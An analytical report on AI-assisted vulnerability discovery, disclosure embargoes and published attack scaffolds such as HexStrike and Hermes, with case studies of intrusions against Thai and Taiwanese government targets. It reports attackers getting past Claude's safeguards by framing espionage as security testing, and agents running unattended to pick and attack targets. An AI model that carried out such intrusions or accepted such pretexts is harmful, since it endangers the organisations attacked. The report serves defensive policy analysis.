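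This is why Project Zero decided in November to stop waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing details. *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* (2026) reports that Condon, of VulnCheck, also expects attackers to turn patches into exploits quickly. Suzu Labs gives the example of LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to language models. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in it within 36 hours of the public advisory.

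It is harder to find the effect in the statistics. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI was the direct cause of breaches, and traces most of them to ordinary human and system failures. Rapid7 credits AI with making established methods faster. VulnCheck's counts, turned into percentages here, show when attackers first used the flaws in each period:

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
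|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the CVE entry | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

In half a year, attackers began exploiting 75 flaws within a month of publication (second row), almost as many as the 80 in the whole of 2025. This is consistent with attackers having become quicker at working from advisories and patches, but doesn't establish it. The combined share of the first two rows barely changes, at 38 and 39 per cent, and a small shift in how promptly CVE entries appear would move flaws from one row to the other.

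AI has more clearly increased the number of flaws people find. CVE entries rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent. VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 per cent), about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck concluded that the danger from such discoveries had been real but modest so far. However, its data end in June, and attacks often come months after a flaw is published.

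### The argument over embargoes

If one person can find a flaw by asking a language model, so can another. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, raised this problem in April on oss-security, a mailing list about the security of open-source software. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes an unending flood of AI-assisted reports. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw reported this way, which would make an embargo pointless. Stanley also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, and that a secret flaw might therefore resurface in someone else's session.

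Bachmeyer (2026) replied that the bigger risk was other people making the same discovery, and that maintainers should treat flaws found by language models as already public. Tarreau (2026), a longtime Linux developer, had begun doing so by removing unneeded detail from the notes on a fix, merging the fix and issuing a release quickly. Tarreau thinks determined attackers don't need the best model, because they can find the same flaw by running a small one several times. On this view, an embargo only leaves users exposed for longer.

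Dahlman (2026) gave the main defence of embargoes in the April exchange. In response to the worry about training, Dahlman pointed out that the list and its private counterparts allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a large model. Dahlman also objected to treating all AI discoveries alike, because almost anyone could repeat a discovery made with a small model on a home computer, but that may not be true of one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing.

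Dahlman also objected that ending the embargo would strain the people who have to write the fixes. AI has made flaws much easier to find and report, but it has not made them easier to fix to the same degree. Ending the embargo turns each report into an emergency without adding any maintainers, and the interruptions slow down the rest of their work.

VulnCheck's account of Anthropic's programme for finding flaws offers some support for this. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, of which 126 had led to published CVE entries by the middle of 2026. More than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's policy without any new disclosures. Not every finding is a real flaw, so the first two numbers overstate the backlog, but the missed deadlines suggest that even a well-funded finder can produce more reports than anyone can process on schedule.

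The Linux kernel's maintainers sided with Tarreau. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed the rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". Tarreau replied on the kernel mailing list (2026) that this would help the security team a lot, but he had reservations. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public. The rule arrived with Linux 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The maintainers say they treat such bugs as public because several researchers tend to report them around the same time, often on the same day.

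That is direct evidence of rediscovery, which Rescorla had called an open question, but only among honest researchers, who tend to point the same popular models at the same well-known code and report what they find. Attackers have the same models, so it is reasonable to assume that they find many of the same flaws without reporting them, though the 1.3 per cent exploitation rate does not suggest that they were using AI-found flaws unusually often before July.

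AI affects both sides of Rescorla's test for whether disclosure is worthwhile. It raises the chance of rediscovery, which favours shorter embargoes. But it also helps attackers build an exploit from what the finder publishes, so disclosing a flaw before there is a patch does more harm than it used to. Tarreau's practice avoids the second problem because users get the fix when the flaw is disclosed, but it suits only projects that can write and release a fix within days.

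### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on more than 70 per cent of websites, by some estimates. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, described the background the same day in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

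A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew of a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes on many other developers. The security team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation now calls this delay "a structural failure".

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem. The security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. The Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent. The rediscovery is less striking than it looks, though, because Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so both were examining the same code in the same weeks. An attacker choosing among all software would have been less likely to find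 this flaw on that day.

The fix was the Foundation's top priority from then on. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, but it still took 71 days. Meanwhile, other reports kept arriving. Since the start of July, the security team had published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

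The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that rumours then spread on social media and the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate on the afternoon of 20 October. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, which gave away further details and kept circulating after the firm deleted it. People posted supposed exploits that evening, but the Foundation found none that worked. It brought the release forward by a day but could not release the fix sooner because it was still being packaged.

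Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-to-run software, had received the patch in advance so that its users could update at the moment of disclosure, but it published the fix early on 21 October, before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up. The Foundation, quoted by Greig, complained that "any attacker could now study the fix in binary form" while other users still had nothing to install. If attacks had been spreading, Chainguard could have fairly argued for an early release to everyone. Instead, it gave its own customers a few hours' head start and put all other PHP users at greater risk.

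Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes. It could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Mass activity began only shortly after the patches came out, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. If the 17 October attempt counts as the first attack, Mandiant's measure would be minus four days for this flaw, even though most attackers started using it after the patch.

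The embargo thus seems to have protected users for about eight weeks after three separate teams had found the flaw. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, so this isn't proof, but it is evidence against the view that any flaw found with AI is effectively public. The leaks came from people inside the embargo or close to it. Keeping a flaw secret gets harder the more companies a project has to warn in advance, whatever tools attackers have.

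The case also bears on the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic have announced. A 60-day deadline running from 11 August would have expired on 10 October, 11 days before the patch, and a 30-day deadline would have expired 41 days before it. Unless the finder made an exception, full details of an attack on much of the web would have become public with no fix available. The two years of drift before August show that PHP's developers needed outside pressure, and the report of a working attack supplied it. The team was already working around the clock after that, so a deadline probably would not have produced a faster fix.

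Even the 71 days were not enough. Two days after the October release, someone publicly disclosed a related flaw (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), and users waited until 19 November for the fix. The November release repaired seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

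### How long users take to patch

PHP's developers release a new version, distributors package it, and the people who run each server must then install it. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an engineer who worked on the fixes discusses why they take longer to arrive than a browser update. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many operators spent 21 October finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. Some companies and governments took their websites offline instead.

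Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. About 85,000 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, were on the newest releases available before the emergency. At least 758,000 were on versions so old that the project no longer fixes them. These counts do not show exactly how many servers were vulnerable, because some distributors add security fixes to old versions without changing the version number. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

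VulnCheck's figures, which cover all kinds of software, support the same conclusion. In 30 per cent of the cases from the first half of 2026, the first evidence of an attack came more than a year after the flaw was published, which suggests that many users had still not patched.

Governments have started to set deadlines for users, in addition to relying on deadlines for vendors. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to put off the rest. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that CISA did this partly because AI is finding more flaws and there is less time to fix them. Agencies may have only three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Suzu Labs gives the earlier default as two weeks.

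Three days is a sensible target for a flaw that attackers learn about from its patch. But the order covers only federal agencies, and they can meet the deadline only if a patch exists. If a server runs an unmaintained version of PHP, its operator can either upgrade, which may break the website, or take the site down.

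## What happened when attack tools and agents were published

An exploit stops working against anyone who installs the patch for it. A tool for breaking into computers stays useful longer, because its users can add new exploits or use it on accounts with weak passwords. A scaffold that can attack networks is more like such a tool than like a single exploit. Security researchers have published and argued about these tools for more than twenty years.

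### The dispute over offensive security tools

Offensive security tools simulate attacks so that organisations can find their weak points. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, is a free collection of exploits for many flaws. Benjamin Delpy's Mimikatz, from 2011, recovers passwords from the memory of Windows computers. Cobalt Strike, on sale since 2012, lets a tester control computers after a break-in, as a real intruder would.

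Delpy published Mimikatz after Microsoft had played down the weakness behind it, and Microsoft later changed how Windows handles passwords. This is the kind of result that supporters of full disclosure hope for. But attackers kept using the tool. NotPetya, malware that did billions of dollars of damage in 2017, six years after Delpy's release, contained a version of Mimikatz.

Litvak (2020), a researcher at the security company Intezer, summarised the dispute over free attack tools in *VB2020*. Critics, who mostly work in defence, object that the tools arm attackers and spare them the expense of developing their own. Supporters answer that the tools educate defenders, keep testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession. Litvak noted that very little evidence supported either side.

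There is good evidence that attackers use these tools. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that in 2020 the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 command-and-control servers, which intruders use to direct the computers they have broken into. Cobalt Strike accounted for 1,441 of them and Metasploit for 1,122, together about a quarter. An honest tester's server can look much like a criminal's, so the count may include both.

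Attackers often copy published code into their own larger programs, where it is hard to spot, partly because the same source code can produce different machine code. To find it, Litvak compiled dozens of published libraries in every way he could and searched Intezer's malware database for the resulting patterns. He found many connections between tools and attacker groups that security companies had not reported. He combined these with published reports in a public map, which covered 129 tools according to *malware gangs love open source* (2020).

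The map cannot show what those groups would have done without the published code. A skilled group might have written its own in a few weeks, while an unskilled one might have had no tool at all. Litvak noticed that attackers rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to use, even powerful ones. He suggested that authors keep their code hard to use, or at least plant unusual values in it that defenders can recognise. Agent scaffolding makes the first suggestion less effective, because a language model can read the manual and operate a difficult tool for its user.

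### What defenders gain

The clearest benefit of publishing attack tools is that organisations can use them to test their own security. Heppner, in *SophosLabs*, compares this to checking whether a door is locked, and notes that most of the tools are open source and free to download. A small organisation that cannot afford commercial software can therefore run the same tests as a large one. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) adds that published tools help new researchers learn, though nobody has measured that benefit.

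Published code also helps defenders recognise attacks. Litvak turned his patterns into detection rules, which search files for code from a known tool. Attackers can easily change a program's text labels, but the code is harder to disguise. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Intezer found many malware samples from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, by searching for code from a published library that the group had used to save work. Almost no antivirus product had detected the samples.

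Such rules depend on attackers reusing code without changing it much, and language models make it easier to change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware that uses a model to rewrite its code, or includes harmless decoy code, to escape detection. Much of this is still experimental, but defenders can't assume detection rules will work as well against the next published tool as they did against Lazarus.

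### Exploit code and GitHub's rule

None of this shows whether releasing attack code leads to more attacks, and the honeypot study by Arora and colleagues was too small to settle the question. A dispute over Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, illustrates why the effect is hard to isolate.

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft patched several Exchange flaws that attackers were already using. Eight days later, a researcher named Nguyen Jang posted exploit code for the flaws on GitHub. GitHub removed it within hours, explaining that attackers were exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. Critics pointed out that Microsoft owns GitHub, and that GitHub had long hosted exploits for other companies' products.

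By then, according to the security company ESET, at least ten hacking groups were attacking Exchange servers. These groups did not need Jang's code, although less skilled attackers might have found it useful. Nobody could tell how many attacks GitHub had prevented by removing the code, because attacks were already spreading, many servers were unpatched, and other people were working on their own exploits.

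After asking its users for comments, GitHub published a new policy in June 2021 that expressly permits exploits, malware samples and tools that serve both attack and defence. When attackers are abusing a particular item very widely in an ongoing campaign, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and removes it only as a last resort. The rule suits exploit code for one flaw, since the emergency passes once most users have patched. A general-purpose agent with a hundred thousand honest users would hardly ever qualify for removal, whatever a few users did with it.

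### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI is an open-source scaffold for security testing released in 2025. It connects language models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 existing security tools, so a user can give a short instruction and let the model choose and run them. It also retries failed steps.

Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) made HexStrike famous. Check Point, a security company, reported that within hours of HexStrike's release, attackers on criminal forums were discussing using it against three flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies rely on for remote access. One poster claimed to have exploited the flaws with HexStrike, and others offered lists of apparently vulnerable devices for sale. The widely repeated claim that HexStrike cuts the time to exploit a flaw from days to under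 ten minutes also comes from people on these forums.

Check Point concluded that attackers were already using HexStrike against live flaws, but it did not identify a victim. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* more cautiously called the posters "alleged threat actors". People who sell access to computers have a reason to exaggerate, and Check Point's article ends by promoting its own products.

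Break-ins at the time are also inconclusive evidence. When Citrix disclosed the three flaws on 26 August, attackers were already exploiting the most serious one. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* (2025) reports that the number of devices exposed to that flaw fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in about a week. The forum users were therefore competing with attackers who had started earlier, for fewer and fewer vulnerable devices.

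Firmer evidence came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected Chinese group had used HexStrike against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. The operators paired HexStrike with a separate memory system so the agent could keep track of what it had found and move from one tool to another without help. Google describes this as reconnaissance and does not report a break-in at either target.

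The same group also used Strix, another published scaffold, to look for flaws and check them, so it had at least one alternative to HexStrike for part of the work. HexStrike connected the model to the tools, which saves a user some programming, but the model and the tools came from elsewhere.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who built their own scaffold around Claude Code and aimed it at about 30 organisations, breaking into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

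Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, counting every task equally. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. ICAEW's *november cyber roundup* notes that the model's output included made-up usernames and passwords, and public information presented as secret, so someone had to check its work. Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little for outside experts to confirm its account.

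Withholding a public scaffold would not have stopped this campaign, because a state-backed team with programmers can evidently build what it needs. But the group did start from published parts. It used a commercial coding agent and mostly open-source testing tools, and it worked out how to divide the attack into tasks and coordinate them.

Simpler setups soon worked too. The security company Trend Micro found an exposed server containing an attacker's conversations with a command-line AI agent. According to these, the attacker compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, and in some cases stole the data they were after. These attacks came weeks before the release of Hermes, the scaffold involved in the best-known cases of the following summer.

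### Hermes, with and without its operator

Hermes Agent is a general-purpose scaffold that the AI company Nous Research released as open source in February 2026. It runs continuously, keeps a memory between sessions and can save successful procedures as "skills" for later use. An option called YOLO mode lets it run commands without human approval. By July, more than 140,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking it.

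In the most informative case, a Chinese-speaking attacker worked both by hand and with Hermes, using the Chinese model DeepSeek. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the attacker's files. In a session on 7 May 2026, the attacker gave the agent a task and apparently left it alone. The agent picked a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and downloaded a public exploit. It listed 84 systems running Langflow and found one with a vulnerable version. The attack failed because the system's settings did not allow it.

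A fixed script would have stopped there, but the agent went on to compare ten families of products, look for recent exploits and choose n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n systems it had located in China, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. These attacks failed too, because the exploit needed a page open to the public and the pages the agent found required a login.

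The operator did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. All the harm that Unit 42 confirmed came from these manual attacks. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the manual attacks used different flaws against different targets, and those flaws may have been easier to exploit.

Unit 42 argues that the agent narrowly failed and would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings. That is plausible, though a login page is a common defence. Unit 42's estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes seems generous for a search of this size, much of which an ordinary script could have done. Hermes clearly added persistence, because it chose a new target after each failure without waiting for instructions.

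Hermes also exposed the whole operation. In response to a command from the operator, it started a file server in a folder that held the operator's keys, target lists and logs, and Unit 42 found them there. Hunt.io and Trend Micro also made their discoveries through exposed servers. The public record therefore covers mostly careless operators, and more careful ones may get better results.

### The Thai finance ministry

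*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes an intrusion that the researchers found while it was under way. Between 9 and 13 July, Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, copied 585 files from a machine in Hong Kong. The files included exploits, stolen credentials, programs for keeping control of a computer, and logs from the Hermes agent. The attacker had got into several of the ministry's systems, but the researchers don't know how.

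Five log files record Hermes surveying ministry computers for ways to gain more privileges and searching a folder of office documents and personnel records. It ran in YOLO mode, with nobody approving each command. For the survey, it used a well-known open-source script that any tester could have run by hand. The logs don't show Hermes making the original break-in, and the researchers found no evidence that the documents left the network. The logs therefore support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that Hermes largely drove the operation.

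The attacker was already inside the ministry's systems, with stolen passwords and scripts written for this target, and could have managed without Hermes. The agent probably saved time on a tedious part of the work. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry has not acknowledged the incident, so the account depends on the files and Hunt.io's reading of them.

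Hermes left recognisable traces, as did the published library that Lazarus used. Its web control panel returns a distinctive response, and a search for that response found about 5,900 results in a month. Most of these probably belong to people with innocent uses for an agent, so defenders can't treat every Hermes user as an intruder. They can still block or watch a server if they have other reasons to suspect it.

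### The attacks on Taiwan's government

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream published the most serious case. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that attackers combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and ran them on open-source models. Over four days at the start of July, several agents worked in parallel on different targets. Dream says they compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses.

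The Taiwanese government confirmed part of this. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs detected attacks on government agencies in July that combined manual work with help from AI agents. The ministry named OpenClaw but not Hermes, and said that the agencies had dealt with the incident. Dream had declined to name the victim or share its data with Reuters, and the Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) therefore overstates what the ministry confirmed by including Dream's figures and its description of the attack as near-autonomous.

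Tenable, also a security company, reports that the agents relied on weak passwords, badly configured systems and information exposed on the government's own websites. No single software flaw explains the campaign, and faster patching would have done little to stop the agents. Tenable concludes that they used familiar techniques but could work faster and on many targets at once.

The published scaffolds, Hermes and OpenClaw, provided the basic loop, the memory and the connections to tools. The attackers added a system for ranking leads by their chance of success, coordination for up to eight agents at a time, and sessions in which the agents looked up techniques suited to the target. Dream stresses that making such a system work takes far more than running a model. The published code saved the attackers some work, but a team able to write these additions could probably have written the loop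 as well.

Tenable disagrees about the skill involved. It points out that the lone operator Unit 42 found had built comparable tools from the same free software, and infers that the barrier to such attacks has collapsed. But the agents in Taiwan compromised 85 accounts, while the lone operator's agent compromised nothing. Free scaffolding gave both attackers a working agent, so the difference in results probably came partly from the custom work and partly from the targets' defences.

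People also remained in charge throughout. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that somebody had to choose the victim, set the objective and give the order.

### Cheap models and ready-made frameworks

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September 2026. The NCSC blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds designed for red teaming, the practice of testing an organisation by imitating a real attacker. Attackers were pairing these frameworks with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

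The NCSC named Artex as the framework drawing the most attention at the time. Attackers had reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that other attacks caused downtime or gave intruders a foothold from which people or agents could continue the attack.

The agency also stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that their agents ran tools any typical attacker could already get. But attacks had become faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent. This fits the cases in Thailand and Taiwan. A published scaffold can therefore have a real effect even when it contains nothing new, because an attacker who can try every weakness on a thousand networks will find some that nobody has fixed.

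"A marked rise" is hard to interpret without figures. Martin (2026) had reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true. Some attackers may have handed work to agents that they would otherwise have done themselves, so AI-assisted attacks rose faster than attacks overall. Reports from autumn victims may also have taken time to arrive.

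Defenders can download the same frameworks, but may be slower to benefit. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, believes defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can start using an agent right away, but a company first has to agree on who may run it on the company's network and who is responsible if it causes an outage.

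### Whether anyone could withdraw the tools

The case of Cobalt Strike, a paid-for attack tool, suggests that an owner with a licence to enforce can make a leaked tool scarcer. Its maker vetted buyers, but pirated copies spread widely among criminals. In 2023 its current owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and a health-sector group in obtaining a US court order against servers running such copies. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. That is the company's own figure, and some criminals will have switched to other tools.

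The developer of an open-source scaffold cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Tenable notes that Hermes and OpenClaw remain freely available under permissive licences, which allow anyone to copy and change the code. If Nous Research deleted Hermes, existing copies would still work and their owners could legally share them. If a company hosts the model, the model is often easier to withdraw than the scaffold.

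| Case | Who could withdraw the scaffold | Who could cut off the model |
|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | Nobody, since the code is public | The provider, for hosted models such as Claude |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Anthropic for Claude Code; nobody outside the group for its own framework | Anthropic, which closed the accounts |
| Lone operator with Hermes | Nobody | DeepSeek, whose hosted service the operator used |
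| Thai finance ministry | Nobody | Not publicly known |
| Taiwanese government | Nobody | Nobody, if the attackers ran the open models themselves |
| Attacks described by the NCSC | Nobody, where the code is public | Nobody for open models; the provider for resold access, once it notices |

The lone operator's case shows how far this control reaches. The operator had also set up OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, through an intermediary that made the traffic harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after repeated attempts it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. OpenAI disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings, but by then the operator could do the same work with Hermes and DeepSeek.

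## Where the comparison with software flaws fails

A vendor can fix a published flaw for every user of its product. No single update could protect everyone from a published attack agent such as Hermes, because the agent isn't tied to a product. Organisations can still strengthen their own networks. Publishing security information does more good than harm only under certain conditions, which software flaws usually meet and agent scaffolds often don't.

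### Help for attackers and help for defenders

Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) explains how they can each be right in their own setting. Whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Either effect can be large or small, which gives four cases.

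| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish, so that outsiders can find and fix mistakes | Information sharing: both sides gain, so the audience matters |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: publication changes little | Military: keep it secret |

Computer security often falls in the open-source case because attackers can try repeatedly. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit hidden under leaves on a garden path. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who gets past it can tell others where it is. Hackers can likewise probe a firewall or a popular program many times with little effort and share what they learn, so secrecy about its design soon stops helping. AI agents make such probing even easier, which strengthens this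 part of the argument.

Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected to comparing physical and computer security at all, since people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hack. This weakens the model because Swire expected defenders to learn from repeated attacks as well, and they can't learn from attacks they never see. Bilge and Dumitras found that zero-day attacks can go unnoticed for months.

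An attack scaffold belongs in the information-sharing case of Swire's model, because testers and intruders can both use it. The model is least helpful in that case. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model ranks the help to attackers and defenders only as high or low, so it can't settle a case in which both are high. Swire did conclude that publication helps defenders more when they are numerous, nobody can order them to act, and there is no way to reach them without also reaching attackers. Defenders against AI agents are numerous and independent, but a builder can reach some of them privately, which weakens the case for publishing to everyone.

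*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to the model, adds that owners keep secrets to beat their competitors. A company that withholds its agent for safety may also be protecting its product.

### The factors behind the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe divided the two effects into smaller factors. Two of these determine how much a publication helps attackers.

The first is counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Another researcher might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility. If everyone publishes because someone else soon will, everything gets published, so they advise researchers to make the decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a profession setting its rules, but a lone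 builder who follows it may protect nobody by withholding a scaffold that attackers can already download in five other versions.

The second factor is whether attackers can apply the knowledge. That depends on whether they find the publication and understand it, and whether it contains everything they need. Attackers can also use some defensive knowledge against defenders, for instance by studying a detection system to learn how to avoid it.

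Both factors matter for defenders too. A large technology company may already know everything in the publication, in which case it gains nothing. Three more factors then affect whether defenders can do anything useful with what they learn:

- **Resources for finding a solution.** How many more people will work on the problem once they know about it?
- **An effective solution.** Can a small change remove the weakness, or is it part of the basic design? If nobody can remove it, is detecting attacks enough?
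- **The cost of spreading the solution.** Can one company make the change for everyone, or must thousands of people act?

A vendor can often write a patch for a software flaw in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. In buildings where one master key opens every door, anyone with an ordinary key could work out the master key's shape. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing was normal among people used to software patches.

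Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". The invented figures below show the chance that different people could get an attack agent working within a month.

| Person | Without publication | With publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| Competent programmer | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
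| Experienced attack team | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

A publication's original ideas help experts who had nearly reached them, while its code is more useful to people who could not have written it.

### Applying the factors to a scaffold

| Factor | Flaw in a maintained program | General-purpose attack scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Often likely, since others can find the same flaw | Likely for the basic loop, less so for well-tested prompts and methods |
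| Ability to apply the knowledge | Attackers still need an exploit | The code is ready to run, and a model can help run it |
| Resources for finding a solution | The vendor, often with outside help | Many separate defenders, with nobody responsible for the whole problem |
| Effective solution | Usually a patch | Many different repairs, and some detection |
| Cost of spreading it | One update, often automatic | Each organisation must find and fix its own weaknesses |

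The second row has changed most since 2020. RAND, a research institute, found that AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage on a set of hacking challenges, and that they almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The models solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. Real networks are harder than practice challenges, which have no defenders and always have a solution. But the result suggests that people now need much less skill to use a scaffold.

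Better models also reduce the skill needed to build a scaffold. In the invented example, a better model might raise the novice's chance of success with the published scaffold from 6 to 60 per cent, and the programmer's chance without it from 20 to 70 per cent. Publishing the scaffold would then help novices much more and programmers much less. Better models can therefore make a release more or less dangerous overall, depending on how many novices and how many programmers want to attack someone.

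The last two rows of the table need a qualification. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is harder to defend against than software flaws largely because it exploits social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no software patch can remove. An agent that breaks into networks mostly attacks computers, which are easier to fix than social habits, so in this respect it is closer to a software flaw than GPT-2 was.

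The repairs exist, but there are too many of them and no one is in charge. The agents that attacked Taiwan's government exploited weak passwords and badly configured systems. An administrator can fix either in minutes, but someone has to notice the problem first, and no administrator learned from the publication of Hermes where to look. The master-key problem also required each building's owner to act, but it was simpler in one way because every owner had the same weakness and could learn about it from a single announcement.

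### The model can change after release

An exploit does much the same thing for as long as it works. A scaffold becomes more capable when its user connects it to a better model, even if its author has stopped working on it.

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a small penetration-testing scaffold, about 600 lines of Python, in which the model is easy to swap. A planner keeps a list of tasks and picks the next one. An executor then attempts that task by running commands on a Linux computer connected to the target network, and reports back. The scaffold erases the executor's history after each task so that one confused attempt doesn't affect the next.

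The target was Game of Active Directory, a practice network of Windows servers. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), an earlier version of the scaffold used OpenAI's o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor. It took over an average of 1.8 accounts per run across six two-hour runs. The newer version did far better with newer models.

| Version and model | Accounts taken over per hour | Cost per account |
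|---|---|---|
| 2025, o1 and GPT-4o | 0.9 | $17.47 |
| 2026, Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | $0.11 |
| 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8 | $0.74 |

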